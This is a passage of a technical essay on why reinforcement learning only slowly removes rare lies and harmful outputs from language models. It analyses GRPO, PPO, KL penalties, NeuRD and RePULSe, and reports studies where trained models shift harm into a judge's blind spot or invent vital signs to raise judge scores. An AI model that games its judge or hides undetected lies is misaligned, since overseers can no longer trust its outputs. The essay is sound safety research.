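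Lies that the judge misses may become rarer even as they come to make up most of the remaining lies. In the two-lie table, the uncaught lie rises from half of all lies to about 91%, while becoming ten times rarer. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) train a model against harmful answers and measure both the share of the remaining harm that falls in the judge's blind spot and how often the model produces such blind-spot harm. They call it concentration if the share rises while the amount falls, and escape if the amount rises.

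The main judge, a commercial system called Jev, estimates the probability that an answer is harmful. The blind spot consists of harmful answers that Jev passes as safe with at least 93% confidence. Before training, Jev did this with 30 of the 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, or 11%. In the same test, it never confidently flagged a harmless answer as harmful.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on a mix of harmful and ordinary requests. On harmful requests, the reward was one minus the probability of harm that Jev gave. A separate model, Qwen3Guard, measured the harm without affecting the rewards. By its labels, the amount of harm in the blind spot fell in all 11 runs with this reward, seven of them by a statistically significant amount.

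In one of the main Llama runs, blind-spot harm fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful requests. All other harm fell from about 8.8% to 2.5%, so the blind spot's share of the total grew from 14% to 18%. The two-lie table shows the same pattern in a more extreme form. Under the tabular formula, indirect pressure alone would have made blind-spot harm about 1.9 times rarer, but it became 2.7 times rarer. The model may have generalised from the harm that Jev recognised, and the graded reward probably also helped, since even a confident pass can earn slightly less than a refusal.

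#### The same judge with a yes-or-no reward

When the researchers rounded Jev's probability to a reward of 0 or 1, blind-spot harm rose in both Llama runs, from 2.4% to 3.9% and from 2.0% to 3.7%. Under this reward, every harmful answer that Jev scores as probably safe earns as much as a refusal, so nothing pushes against it directly. That explains why the harm might stop falling, but not why it rose. The increase was significant only on medical and mental-health requests.

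A standard safety benchmark would not have revealed this. On HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, both models did better after training with the rounded reward than before. The rounded reward reduced the harm that Jev could detect by enough to improve the overall score, even as harm in Jev's blind spot increased.

#### Can a second judge cover the gap?

Adding judges helps less than one might expect because judges tend to miss the same things. People reviewed 200 answers from late in two of the Llama runs and found ten harmful ones that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o-mini, the researchers' backup judge, caught none of the ten, and two stronger recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one. Gupta and Joshi report a similar overlap from another study, in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent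 ones.

The measurements of blind-spot harm depend on fallible judges too. When the researchers replaced Jev with an open model called WildGuard, blind-spot harm showed no clear change as measured by Qwen3Guard, but as measured by gpt-oss-120b it roughly doubled in one of the two runs, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Measuring models can also overstate harm. Of the answers that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe or controversial, only 13% were harmful according to the final human labels, though the two reviewers often disagreed.

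## Do the algorithms used on language models avoid the problem?

These algorithms mostly don't avoid the problem. GRPO, PPO and the usual optimisers change how strongly training corrects a lie after the model tells it. But when lies are rarer than one per group of answers, the average push against them still shrinks in proportion to p. Entropy and KL penalties can speed up convergence, but the resulting policy still lies occasionally. Natural gradients and replicator dynamics do remove the factor p from the average update, but when training works from samples, they have to give a rare lie an enormous weight each time it appears.

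### GRPO's division by the spread of rewards

As the previous section noted, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation limits what a harsher penalty can do. To see why, suppose a group has G answers, of which G − 1 are honest and earn 1, and one is a lie that earns 1 − C. The average is 1 − C/G, so the lie is C(G − 1)/G below it. The standard deviation is C√(G − 1)/G. Dividing one by the other gives the lie an advantage of

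−√(G − 1)

and each honest answer an advantage of 1/√(G − 1). The penalty C has cancelled out. In a group of eight, the lie gets −2.65 whether it costs 0.01 or 100. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the general version for any number of failures in a group. With only two answers, according to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), nothing survives the division except which answer scored higher.

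In real groups, the honest answers also differ in reward, so the size of the penalty for lying still affects the advantage, but not much. Suppose a group of eight contains one lie and seven honest answers whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2. With a penalty of 0.1, the lie gets an advantage of −0.46. With a penalty of 1 it gets −2.30, and with a penalty of 10 it gets −2.64. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 therefore strengthens the push against the lie by about 15%.

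The cancellation also strengthens the push against lies with small reward gaps. If the honest answers all earn the same reward, a lie with a gap of 0.01 gets the same push as one with a gap of 1, whereas plain policy gradient would push against the first a hundred times more weakly than the second. If the honest answers' rewards have a spread of 0.2, most of this benefit is gone, and the lie with the gap of 0.01 gets an advantage of only −0.05.

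#### From p to the square root of p

The push against rare lies depends on how often a group contains one. With rewards of 0 and 1, a group with k lies lowers the lie's log-odds by 2η√(k(G − k))/G in the two-output example. Averaging over k gives the exact sum in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, and the sum's behavior depends on how Gp compares with 1.

When Gp is well below 1, almost every group that contains a lie contains exactly one. This happens with probability of about Gp, and each such group contributes 2η√(G − 1)/G. The average fall in log-odds is therefore about

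2ηp√(G − 1)

which is still linear in p. When Gp is well above 1, nearly every group contains several lies, and k/G is close to p. The average fall is then 2η√(p(1 − p)), which shrinks only as the square root of p.

The table shows the average fall in the lie's log-odds per update, in units of 2η and with a reward gap of 1.

| p | Plain policy gradient | GRPO, groups of 8 | GRPO, groups of 64 | GRPO, unlimited groups |
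|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.026 | 0.067 | 0.099 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00026 | 0.00079 | 0.01 |

Between the last two rows, p falls by a factor of 100. The push falls by a factor of 98 with groups of eight answers, but by a factor of only 10 with unlimited group size. In the square-root regime, each further tenfold reduction in p takes about 3.2 times as long as the one before, compared with ten times as long under plain policy gradient. But staying in that regime requires a group size several times 1/p. For a one-in-a-million lie, each group would need millions of answers to the same prompt, whereas R1-Zero used groups of 16.

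The square root appears because dividing by the spread changes what training maximises. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that with large groups, GRPO maximises the arcsine of the square root of the success rate, rather than the success rate. That function is steep near 0 and 1, so small improvements count for more on prompts that the model almost always gets right or wrong. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes the same division as an adaptive step size.

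A simulation in *Three Operations on One Number* shows how much this helps when the rare output is a good one. The simulation used 6,000 prompts, each with its own independent logit, and ran for 150 training steps with groups of eight. On the hardest quarter of the prompts, GRPO raised the average success rate to 0.99, while the version without the division reached 0.88. DAPO, which replaces groups whose rewards are all identical, as Olmo 3 did, was fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

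With DAPO, the push per answer written is still proportional to p. Every group it keeps gives a substantial correction. With one lie in a group of eight, the lie's log-odds fall by about 0.66η, however rare the lie is. But the model may have to write about 1/p answers to produce one such group, as with Olmo 3.

### Small spreads under PPO and Adam

The clearest early warning about language models concerned the spread of rewards rather than the probability of any one output. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the length of the expected gradient on a prompt is at most

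6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

where L is the length of the response in tokens, and γ measures how strongly the logits respond to a change in the weights. If nearly all the answers that a model gives to a prompt earn the same reward, training hardly changes what it does on that prompt, even if the reward is poor.

The theorem was meant for models that do almost uniformly badly on a prompt, but a rare lie also produces a small spread in reward, since nearly all the answers are good. In the two-output example the standard deviation is Δ√(p(1 − p)), so the bound shrinks as the cube root of p. The true gradient shrinks much faster, in proportion to p. The theorem is therefore correct but loose for rare lies, and the two-output calculation gives a better estimate of the rate.

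Razin and colleagues also showed that PPO has the same problem. PPO usually takes several steps on each batch of answers and limits how far the policy can move from the one that generated them. On the first step the two policies are identical, so PPO's expected gradient is the ordinary policy gradient, including its factor of p. On later steps the two gradients differ by at most a multiple of the distance between the policies.

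Adam, the standard optimiser for these models, does not remove the problem. It divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradients, so small gradients can still produce sizeable steps. In a table with exact gradients, this would largely cancel the factor p, because Adam would rescale the small gradient of the lie's logit separately. But a language model has no weight that affects only one lie. Razin and colleagues point out that Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with almost no spread still contributes almost nothing compared with the other prompts.

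The experiments used Adam and two models that are small by today's standards, GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of seven text-generation datasets, the rewards for many prompts had near-zero spread and a poor average, and reinforcement learning improved those prompts little. Raising the learning rate, changing the temperature and adding an entropy bonus did not fix this adequately. A round of supervised training beforehand worked best. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them.

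That remedy works for rare good answers but does much less against rare lies. In the two-output example, one supervised step on the honest answer lowers the lie's log-odds by 2ηp, which is what policy gradient achieves when p is small and the reward gap is 1. Supervised training avoids the problem when the honest answer is rare, because its gradient is then large, but the gradient is small when the honest answer is already near-certain.

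### Clipping and low-probability tokens

PPO and GRPO limit each batch's influence by clipping. They track the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the batch. For a penalised token, the push stops once the ratio drops below 1 − ε, where ε is a small setting such as 0.2.

Clipping caps the large corrections needed to suppress rare lies. Suppose a single token decides whether the answer is a lie, and each batch containing the lie lowers its probability by 20% before clipping stops the push. Making the lie ten times rarer then takes about ten such batches. If the lie starts at 1 in 10,000 and a batch has 512 answers, only about one batch in 20 contains it at first, and fewer do as it becomes rarer. Direct pressure would therefore need around 700 batches in total, including those without the lie. The cap isn't strict, because a single large step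 can overshoot it.

#### Large gradients from rare tokens

Research from 2025 and 2026 finds that rare tokens have too much influence on training, which at first seems to contradict the whole argument. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the size of the gradient from one sampled token, measured at any layer of the network, lies between two limits proportional to 1 − π, where π is the token's probability. The gradient is therefore large for unlikely tokens and close to zero for nearly certain ones.

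Rare tokens' gradients outweighed those of other tokens when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on logic puzzles with GRPO. Updating the model only on tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of common tokens more than updating on the common tokens directly. After an ordinary update, slightly fewer than half of the rewarded tokens with a probability above 0.75 became more likely.

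These gradients are per sampled token, so there is no contradiction. The factor 1 − π makes the correction large when the model does tell a rare lie, but it does not reflect how seldom that happens. "Rare" here also includes tokens with a probability of 0.1. A batch contains plenty of those, but it may contain none that decide a one-in-a-million lie.

The proposed fix makes training on puzzles more efficient, but it can make training worse at removing rare bad outputs such as lies. Yang and colleagues multiply each token's advantage by απ + 1 − α, with α between 0 and 1, which gives rare tokens less weight. Their second method updates rare tokens separately, before common ones. On the puzzles, the first method improved a 3-billion-parameter model's results by 36%, the second by 39%, and the two together by 46%. But with α at 0.5, the correction for a rare lie would be half as large, and with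 α at 1, the push against it would shrink as the square of p.

#### A reversal when batches are reused

Other researchers had reported gains from the opposite policy of concentrating on tokens where the model is uncertain, which tend to have low probabilities. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) traces the disagreement to how often each study reused its data. Yang and colleagues took two updates per batch, while the other study took 16.

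When the model is updated only a few times on the same answers, the current policy stays close to the one that wrote them, so clipping seldom applies and rare tokens dominate the update. Further updates spread out the ratios between the two policies' token probabilities. The paper estimates that the variance of a token's ratio is proportional to (1 − π)², where π is the token's probability, so rare tokens' ratios vary most and get clipped most. Beyond some degree of reuse, common tokens dominate the update instead. The paper reports this reversal in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. The algorithm it proposes sets separate clipping limits for tokens of different probability.

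When each batch is reused heavily, clipping is more likely to cut off the correction to a lie. But clipping stops the push against a penalised token only after the token's probability has fallen by the permitted amount since the batch was generated, although updates on other tokens may have caused that fall. The damage is also limited because (1 − π)² barely changes once π is small. It rises from 0.06 to 0.56 as π falls from 0.75 to 0.25, but it is practically 1 at both one in a thousand and one in a million. So clipping makes corrections smaller for all rare lies, without adding another factor of p.

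#### Penalties that reach other rare outputs

*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that when training held back penalties on rare tokens, the model's distribution spread out over more alternatives and training collapsed. Stricter clipping of penalised tokens did not make training more stable either.

The tabular setting shows why these penalties have such a large effect. Suppose the honest answer has a probability of 0.9 and the rest is spread thinly over many rare outputs. If the model produces one of the rare outputs and gets an advantage of −A, that output's log-probability falls by about 1.81ηA. The update also raises the honest answer's logit, so the log-probability of every other rare output, including any lie the model didn't tell, falls by about 0.81ηA, almost half as much.

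Rewarding a rare good answer has the opposite effect. It takes probability mainly from the common answer and raises every other rare output, including lies, by about 0.81ηA. The paper notes the same effect for tokens, where reinforcing an unlikely success can raise other unlikely alternatives. Training that is still discovering better answers can therefore make rare lies more common for a while without ever rewarding one.

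### Entropy and KL penalties

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many outputs. It is a special case of the KL penalty in which the reference model gives every output the same probability, so β can stand for the strength of both.

Mei and colleagues proved that with exact gradients an entropy bonus improves convergence from 1/t to an exponential rate. Each update multiplies the remaining error by at most

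1 − ηβ × (the smallest probability of any output)

This does not fully solve the problem of slow elimination, for two reasons. The error is the distance from the best policy under the modified objective, and that policy still produces lies. The rate also depends on the smallest probability, which belongs to the output that training is meant to suppress.

#### The floor

In the two-output example, a KL penalty changes the average fall in the lie's log-odds to

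2ηp(1 − p) × [Δ − β × log(reference odds / current odds)]

The factor p(1 − p) is still there. The second term in the bracket is zero when the policy matches the reference, and grows as the lie becomes rarer than it was in the reference. At every probability below the reference's, the KL penalty therefore makes the push against the lie weaker than it would be without one. The push stops altogether when the bracket reaches zero, which happens at

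odds of the lie = reference odds × e^(−Δ/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the general form, in which the best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by an exponential of its reward and then rescales the results to sum to one. As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes, such a policy gives some probability to every output that the reference does. This helps researchers who want varied outputs, but it also means the best policy can still produce any lie that the reference could.

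Suppose the reference model lies in 1 of every 100 answers and β is 0.1. A caught lie gets 1 less reward than a truthful answer and an uncaught lie gets the same reward, so the average reward gap between truthful answers and lies equals the fraction of lies caught.

| Catch rate | Reward gap | Lie's floor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 in 14,700 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1 in 270 |

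Halving the catch rate doubles the elimination time if there is no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, it also raises the floor, by a factor of about 150 in this example. More training can make up for the longer elimination time but not for the higher floor.

The gap determines which of the two limits applies. In the top row, even without the KL penalty, direct pressure would need about 22 million updates at η = 0.05 to lower the output's probability to 1 in 2.2 million, so a run would normally end long before the floor mattered. In the bottom row, the floor matters almost at once. Lowering the probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 250 takes about 15,000 updates without the penalty and about 48,000 with it, and with the penalty, further training can't lower it below 1 in 270.

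The exponential rate is also slow. With two outputs, an entropy bonus of 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, the floor on the lower-reward output's probability is about 1 in 22,000. Near that floor, the remaining distance in log-odds shrinks by a fraction 2ηβp per update. At η = 0.05, it takes about 2.2 million updates to shrink to 37% of its starting value.

The bonus is more useful when the lie is the common output, because it pushes in the same direction as the reward and helps the honest answer recover. Mei and colleagues suggest using it for a first stage, until the best output is also the most likely one, and then switching it off. The first stage can be long, since their bound on its length grows exponentially with 1/β. After the switch, the policy returns to the 1/t decline.

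#### GRPO's KL penalty works differently

The e^(−Δ/β) formula doesn't apply to the original form of GRPO. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analysed where GRPO settles and found that its penalty has a different effect from the one its designers described. When the samples come from the current policy, the penalty's value correctly estimates the intended KL divergence, but its gradient is that of the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that a number of open-source projects and papers make this kind of mistake, treating the gradient of a KL estimate as the gradient of the KL divergence itself.

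For rare lies the difference is enormous. When the model tells a lie that now has probability p and had probability p_ref in the reference model, GRPO's KL term adds

β × (p_ref/p − 1)

to the lie's advantage. This grows without limit as the lie becomes rarer. In a group of eight the penalty for a lone lie is −√7, or −2.65, and the two cancel when p_ref/p = 1 + √7/β. Vojnovic and Yun mention 0.04 as the default β in a popular software library. At that value the lie settles at about a 67th of its reference probability. If the reference lies once in 100 answers, the trained model lies once in about 6,700.

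With the intended KL penalty, the same β and a reward gap of 1, the floor would be about 1 in 7 trillion. A harsher penalty for lying would lower that floor further, but in GRPO it changes nothing, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the penalty's size. Even without that division, penalizing the KL divergence in the opposite direction leaves a high floor. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the worse outputs then keep a total probability of at most β/Δ times what they had in the reference. With two outputs, the exact factor is β/(Δ + β), which is close to that limit.

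These calculations treat the whole answer as one choice, while real implementations apply the penalty to each token. They also describe where training would end up, but most runs stop earlier. Many recent runs have no KL penalty at all, so a rare output's probability has no floor, but it still declines slowly.

### Removing the factor p

An ordinary gradient step measures the size of an update by how much the logits change, while a natural gradient step measures it by how much the policy's distribution changes. A large change in a rare output's logit barely alters the distribution, so a natural gradient step can change that logit by a large amount.

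NeuRD, the algorithm based on the replicator dynamics, does this at the last stage of the network. Hennes and colleagues prove that it amounts to a natural gradient through the softmax and an ordinary gradient through everything before it. A full natural gradient would require inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, which takes a great deal of computation for a large network, whereas NeuRD changes only one line of the usual algorithm.

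In the two-output example, as shown earlier, NeuRD lowers the lie's log-odds by ηΔ per update at any p. If ηΔ = 1, each tenfold reduction in the odds takes log 10, or about 2.3, updates. The result also holds with more than two outputs, since the difference between the honest answer's advantage and a lie's is always that lie's own reward gap, which doesn't depend on the other errors.

The next table compares the average number of updates it takes to make a lie rarer, starting from 1 in 100. The numbers are in units of 1/η, with a reward gap of 1.

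| Update rule | To 1 in 1,000 | To 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 450 | 500,000 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 170 | 190,000 |
| NeuRD | 2.3 | 9.2 |

The practical evidence comes from games. Hennes and colleagues trained small neural networks on two simplified forms of poker and a bidding card game, and reversed the rewards partway through, so that moves the networks had learned to avoid became good. NeuRD converged faster than policy gradient in all three games and finished closer to equilibrium. Policy gradient's slower convergence is the slow-reversal problem from earlier, in which it takes a long time to revive an output it has suppressed.

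They also recommend limiting the logits to avoid numerical problems, which again keeps the probability of any output above a minimum. If logits have to stay between −5 and 5, the odds of a lie can't go below e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. But a developer could choose a wider range, which would allow much lower odds.

#### The price of working from samples

The 2.3 updates require the advantage of every output, including outputs the model didn't produce. In the card games, a second network estimated the value of every possible move. A language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens at each step. A network that estimated all their values would still have to learn about lies from lies the model had told, or extrapolate from similar ones.

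Alternatively, NeuRD can use only the sampled outputs. Morrill and colleagues showed that it must then give a sampled lie a weight of 1/p to keep the average push constant.

At p = 0.0001 and η = 0.05, the lie does not appear in most stretches of several thousand answers, so nothing pushes it down. When it does appear, its log-odds fall by 500 in a single update. The average is 0.05 per answer, as intended, but the variance of the update grows as 1/p. A judge's mistakes also get the same weight as its correct verdicts, so if the judge wrongly penalises a rare honest answer, one update could remove that answer for good. In a neural network, an update of that size would also disturb everything else that depends on the same weights.

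The compromise that Morrill and colleagues tested divides by p + c instead of p, where c is a small constant. The weight then never exceeds 1/c, and the average push becomes ηΔ × p/(p + c). With c = 0.01, the lie gets half the full push at p = 0.01 but only 1% of it at p = 0.0001. Well below c, the push is linear in p again, though about 50 times as strong as under plain policy gradient. On the scale of the last table, going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would take about 11 updates, and going to 1 in a million would take about 10,000. That is a fiftieth of the number under plain policy gradient, but the number still grows tenfold each time the target probability is ten times smaller.

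Their experiments give little reason to expect the benefit without drawbacks. The full correction was unreliable in the ball-catching game, as described earlier. In the other task, balancing a pole on a cart, all versions of NeuRD did substantially worse than policy gradient, and changing c made little difference. Neither task was chosen to test rare outputs, and all versions used the learning rate that had worked best for policy gradient.

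#### Inverse weighting in language models

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) applies a similar weighting to language models for the opposite purpose, to stop training from settling on one good answer when several are equally good. Its version of GRPO divides each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group. Any outcome that appears in a group of eight has a measured frequency of at least one eighth, however rare it really is, so its weight is at most 8. The push against lies rarer than one in eight therefore stays linear in p.

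The method also changes what training converges to. Sinha and colleagues weight the reward rather than the advantage, and they show that a policy whose probabilities are proportional to the rewards is then a fixed point. This suits a search for varied molecules, which is one of their tests, but it would be a poor way to train against lying. If an honest answer earns 1, an undetected lie earns 1 and a detected lie earns 0, then with a judge that catches half of all lies, the policy would settle on lying a third of the time, and a lie would disappear only if the judge caught it every time.

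No weighting can help with a lie that the model never tells during training. NeuRD would give a one-in-a-million lie a weight of a million, but that weight has no effect unless the lie is sampled. To push against such a lie, a developer has to change which outputs are sampled during training.

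## Do rare bad outputs survive training in practice, and what removes them?

Rare bad outputs survived training in an experiment that could measure their probability exactly. Zhao and colleagues trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a", with outputs of at most two tokens and a reward from a toxicity classifier. They counted an output as bad if it contained any token from a short list, mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the exact total probability of bad outputs by checking each of the roughly 50,000 possible first tokens.

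In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, REINFORCE and PPO both cut the total probability of bad outputs quickly at the start of training, then hardly reduced it further. The tabular formulas predict this shape. Indirect pressure is strong at first, but later the probability falls as 1/t, so the second half of a run only halves it. The result is consistent with a 1/t decline but doesn't confirm it, because the experiment used a neural network and the Adam optimiser, and the paper doesn't report a rate for the slow phase.

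The paper's own method, RePULSe, kept reducing the probability of bad outputs throughout the run and ended at a much lower level. All the methods reached nearly the same average reward, so a developer watching only the reward would not have noticed the difference.

Nothing in this test rewarded fluent writing, and the trained model produced phrases like "member member". Adding a KL penalty of strength 10 restored more natural answers, such as "college professor". With this penalty, RePULSe still produced bad outputs less often than a version of REINFORCE with harsher penalties, and the two had similar average rewards after subtracting the KL penalty.

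### How RePULSe works

RePULSe trains two models. One is the policy that the developer wants to improve. The other, called the proposal, is a language model that learns to write the bad answers the policy might give. It can start as a copy of the policy. For each prompt, a training step goes as follows:

1. The proposal writes several answers, and the reward model scores them.
2. The algorithm gives each answer a weight, so that the weighted answers approximate a target distribution. In the target, an answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the policy times e^(−b × reward), where b sets how strongly the target favours low rewards.
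3. The algorithm updates the proposal to bring it closer to the target.
4. The policy writes several answers of its own, which give an ordinary REINFORCE update.
5. The algorithm adds a second term to that update, which lowers the log-probability of the proposal's answers in proportion to their weights. A setting α controls the strength of this term.

The target includes the policy's own probabilities so that training focuses on bad answers the policy is relatively likely to give. As the policy stops giving one kind of bad answer, the target shifts to others. The proposal has to cover as many kinds of bad answer as possible, so its training objective penalises it heavily for missing part of the target.

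The researchers first tried a different second term, which applied REINFORCE to the bad answers with their own average reward as the baseline. This raised the probability of answers that were bad but not the worst, and the policy soon learned to give them. They also rejected a common alternative called unlikelihood training because it multiplies each token's penalty by π/(1 − π), where π is the token's probability, so the push against rare outputs would again be weak.

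The two-output example shows why RePULSe's second term keeps working when lies are rare. Let s be the lie's probability under the target. On average, the second term lowers the lie's log-odds by

2ηα(s − p)

per update. If lies make up most of the target, s is close to 1 and the push is close to 2ηα, however small p is. The lie's odds under the target are its odds under the policy times e^(bΔ). With b = 10 and a reward gap of 1, that factor is about 22,000, so lies make up at least half of the target until the policy tells them less than once in 22,000 answers.

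The next table compares the average falls in log-odds, in units of 2η, with α = 0.1. The target in the last column contains only answers below a reward cutoff, which here means only lies.

| p | Plain policy gradient | Second term, b = 10 | Second term, cutoff target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.069 | 0.1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.0022 | 0.1 |

With the cutoff target and η = 0.05, making the lie ten times rarer takes about 230 updates at any p. Plain policy gradient takes 90,000 updates to reduce the lie's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. With b = 10, the push eventually becomes proportional to p again, but it is then about 2,200 times as strong as plain policy gradient's.

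These figures assume that the proposal matches the target perfectly. In Zhao and colleagues' limited tests, though, the cutoff target did worse, probably because the proposal learns nothing when none of its answers falls below the cutoff. The exponential target still gives more weight to the worst answers in such a sample, so the proposal can move gradually from mildly bad answers to worse ones.

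### Larger models, cost and limits

Zhao and colleagues also tested RePULSe on two chat models, SmolLM (135 million parameters, answers of up to 20 tokens) and Llama 3.2 (one billion parameters, up to 100 tokens). Both trained on 20,000 prompts, some designed to provoke harmful answers. An answer counted as bad if the reward model scored it below a cutoff, which was set low enough that most answers under it were egregiously bad, so the count missed some milder ones.

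RePULSe gave a better trade-off than the alternatives between the average return (the reward minus the KL penalty) and the rate of bad answers, mainly where bad answers were already rare. The KL penalty creates a floor for that rate, and pushing the rate below the floor lowers the return.

Each RePULSe step takes about twice as much computation as a REINFORCE step because both models have to generate answers. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made only half as many policy updates. It still performed better than the other methods, but the researchers attribute this partly to strong KL penalties, which let training nearly converge in the time available. With weaker penalties, RePULSe performed much worse than the standard methods when those methods had twice as many updates. The researchers expect RePULSe to overtake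 them in longer runs, but did not have the computing power to check.

They also tried an automated attack that adds ten tokens to a prompt and optimises them to elicit a harmful answer. They sampled 1,000 answers to each altered prompt and counted the attack as successful if any answer was bad. RePULSe appeared to make the attacks succeed less often, though the test used only ten prompts.

These tests were too small to show what happens to one-in-a-million outputs. The researchers drew 50,000 test answers from each trained SmolLM model and 10,000 from each Llama model. By the 3/N rule, a Llama model that gives a bad answer an average of three times in 10,000 would still have about a 5% chance of giving none in the test. The researchers measured much smaller probabilities only in the two-token experiment.

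The proposal also has to find bad answers before the policy can learn from them. Zhao and colleagues expect this to be harder with a well-trained starting model, because it gives few bad answers for the proposal to learn from. Larger models might also make the search harder. If the search succeeds, the developer has to keep the resulting model, which specialises in harmful answers, from leaking.

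RePULSe also depends on the reward model to recognise bad answers. The proposal steers sampling toward low-reward answers, so it won't favour a lie that scores as well as the truth. The experiments used the same reward model for training and for counting bad answers, so they could not detect such lies either. Penalising detected lies more strongly could even favour undetected ones, as happened with some of the policies trained against a lie detector.

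### Why drawing more lies isn't enough

Sampling a rare output more often adds no pressure against it on average if the algorithm corrects exactly for the extra samples, so the extra bad answers RePULSe samples may not by themselves explain its success.

Suppose the policy lies once in 10,000 answers and the proposal lies half the time. To estimate the ordinary policy gradient from the proposal's answers, the algorithm has to multiply each lie's contribution by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 10,000 answers, the policy would tell one lie with a weight of 1, on average, and the proposal would tell about 5,000 lies with a weight of 0.0002 each, so the lies' average total weight is 1 in both cases.

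The proposal makes the estimate much less noisy. The policy has a 37% chance of telling no lie in 10,000 draws, while the proposal's total varies by only about 1%. This helps a developer who does only one run, and may also allow a higher learning rate. But at a given learning rate, the lie's expected decline is just as slow as without the proposal. Zhao and colleagues point out that earlier work on rare events in reinforcement learning usually used proposals to reduce the noise in an unchanged objective.

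To increase the expected pressure, a developer has to change the objective. RePULSe does this with its second term. With the cutoff target, it maximises

average reward − α × log(probability of a bad output)

The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, and this division cancels the factor p. Making a lie ten times rarer therefore improves the logarithmic objective by the same amount from any starting point, about 0.23 with α = 0.1. Under the ordinary objective with a reward gap of 1, going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 gives an improvement of 0.009, while going from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million gives only 0.0000009. The exponential target has a similar objective, with the average of e^(−b × reward) inside the logarithm.

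Zhao and colleagues show that the second term is equivalent on average to an extra penalty of e^(−b × reward) × α/Z, where Z is the average of that exponential over the policy's outputs for the prompt. With the cutoff target, the extra penalty for a lie is α/p, so it grows as lies become rarer. This resembles the 1/p weighting in the sampled form of NeuRD. Raising the penalty for lying by a fixed amount would increase the push by a constant factor but leave it proportional to p.

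Even with the right objective, a developer needs samples of the rare output. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of RePULSe that kept the second term but drew all its samples from the policy. This version did worse than the full method where bad answers were rare. If none of the five answers to a prompt is bad, reweighting them can't produce a bad answer. The weights in each group also add up to 1, so a single bad answer can't get enough weight to make up for all the groups that have none.

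### When the judge overrates a rare output

If a judge gives a rare bad output a high reward, sampling that output more often and training on the reward makes it more common. Someone has to correct the judge first, but human experts can label only a small number of outputs. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies which outputs the experts should label.

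Their simplest model has one good output and K equally likely bad ones with total probability ε. The true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for each bad one, but the judge gives every bad output a positive reward. The judge looks accurate on typical answers because the policy rarely gives a bad one. But suppose ε is 1%, the judge scores each bad output 1 higher than the good one, and the KL penalty has strength 0.1. Training to the optimum would then produce a policy that gives bad outputs 99.6% of the time.

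Each expert label corrects the judge's score for one output, so all K bad outputs need a label. Each bad output appears in only ε/K of the policy's answers. If experts label the policy's own answers, finding all the bad outputs takes on the order of (K/ε) × log K labels. With 100 bad outputs and ε = 1%, about 76,000 labels give a 95% chance of finding them all.

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose drawing outputs from a different distribution, which they call the envelope. They assume that the true reward is within a certain distance of the judge's. For each output, they work out the highest probability it could have after training on any reward within that distance. The envelope consists of these maximum probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. It therefore gives substantial weight to any output that training could make common, even if the current policy rarely produces it.

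In the example, about 1,500 labels from the envelope are enough for the same 95% chance. The paper proves that no other way of choosing outputs can improve on the K log K growth by more than a constant factor. These counts assume that a label corrects only one output. A real judge may generalise from a few labels, which would reduce both numbers.

A developer can sample from the envelope by first training a model on the uncorrected judge to see which outputs the judge's errors would encourage. The developer then samples answers from that model and discards some of the more likely ones, so that rare answers make up a larger share of the rest.

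#### Invented vital signs in clinical notes

The researchers tested this with a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge, another Qwen3 model, rewarded complete notes, including vital signs, so inventing a plausible pulse or blood pressure that nobody had mentioned could raise the score. Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs.

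The researchers used GPT-5.6 Terra instead of doctors to score eight notes for quality and flag invented findings. GPT-5.6 Sol then used the results to rewrite the judge's scoring rules. If the original model wrote the eight notes, there is about an 88% chance that none has three or more invented vital signs.

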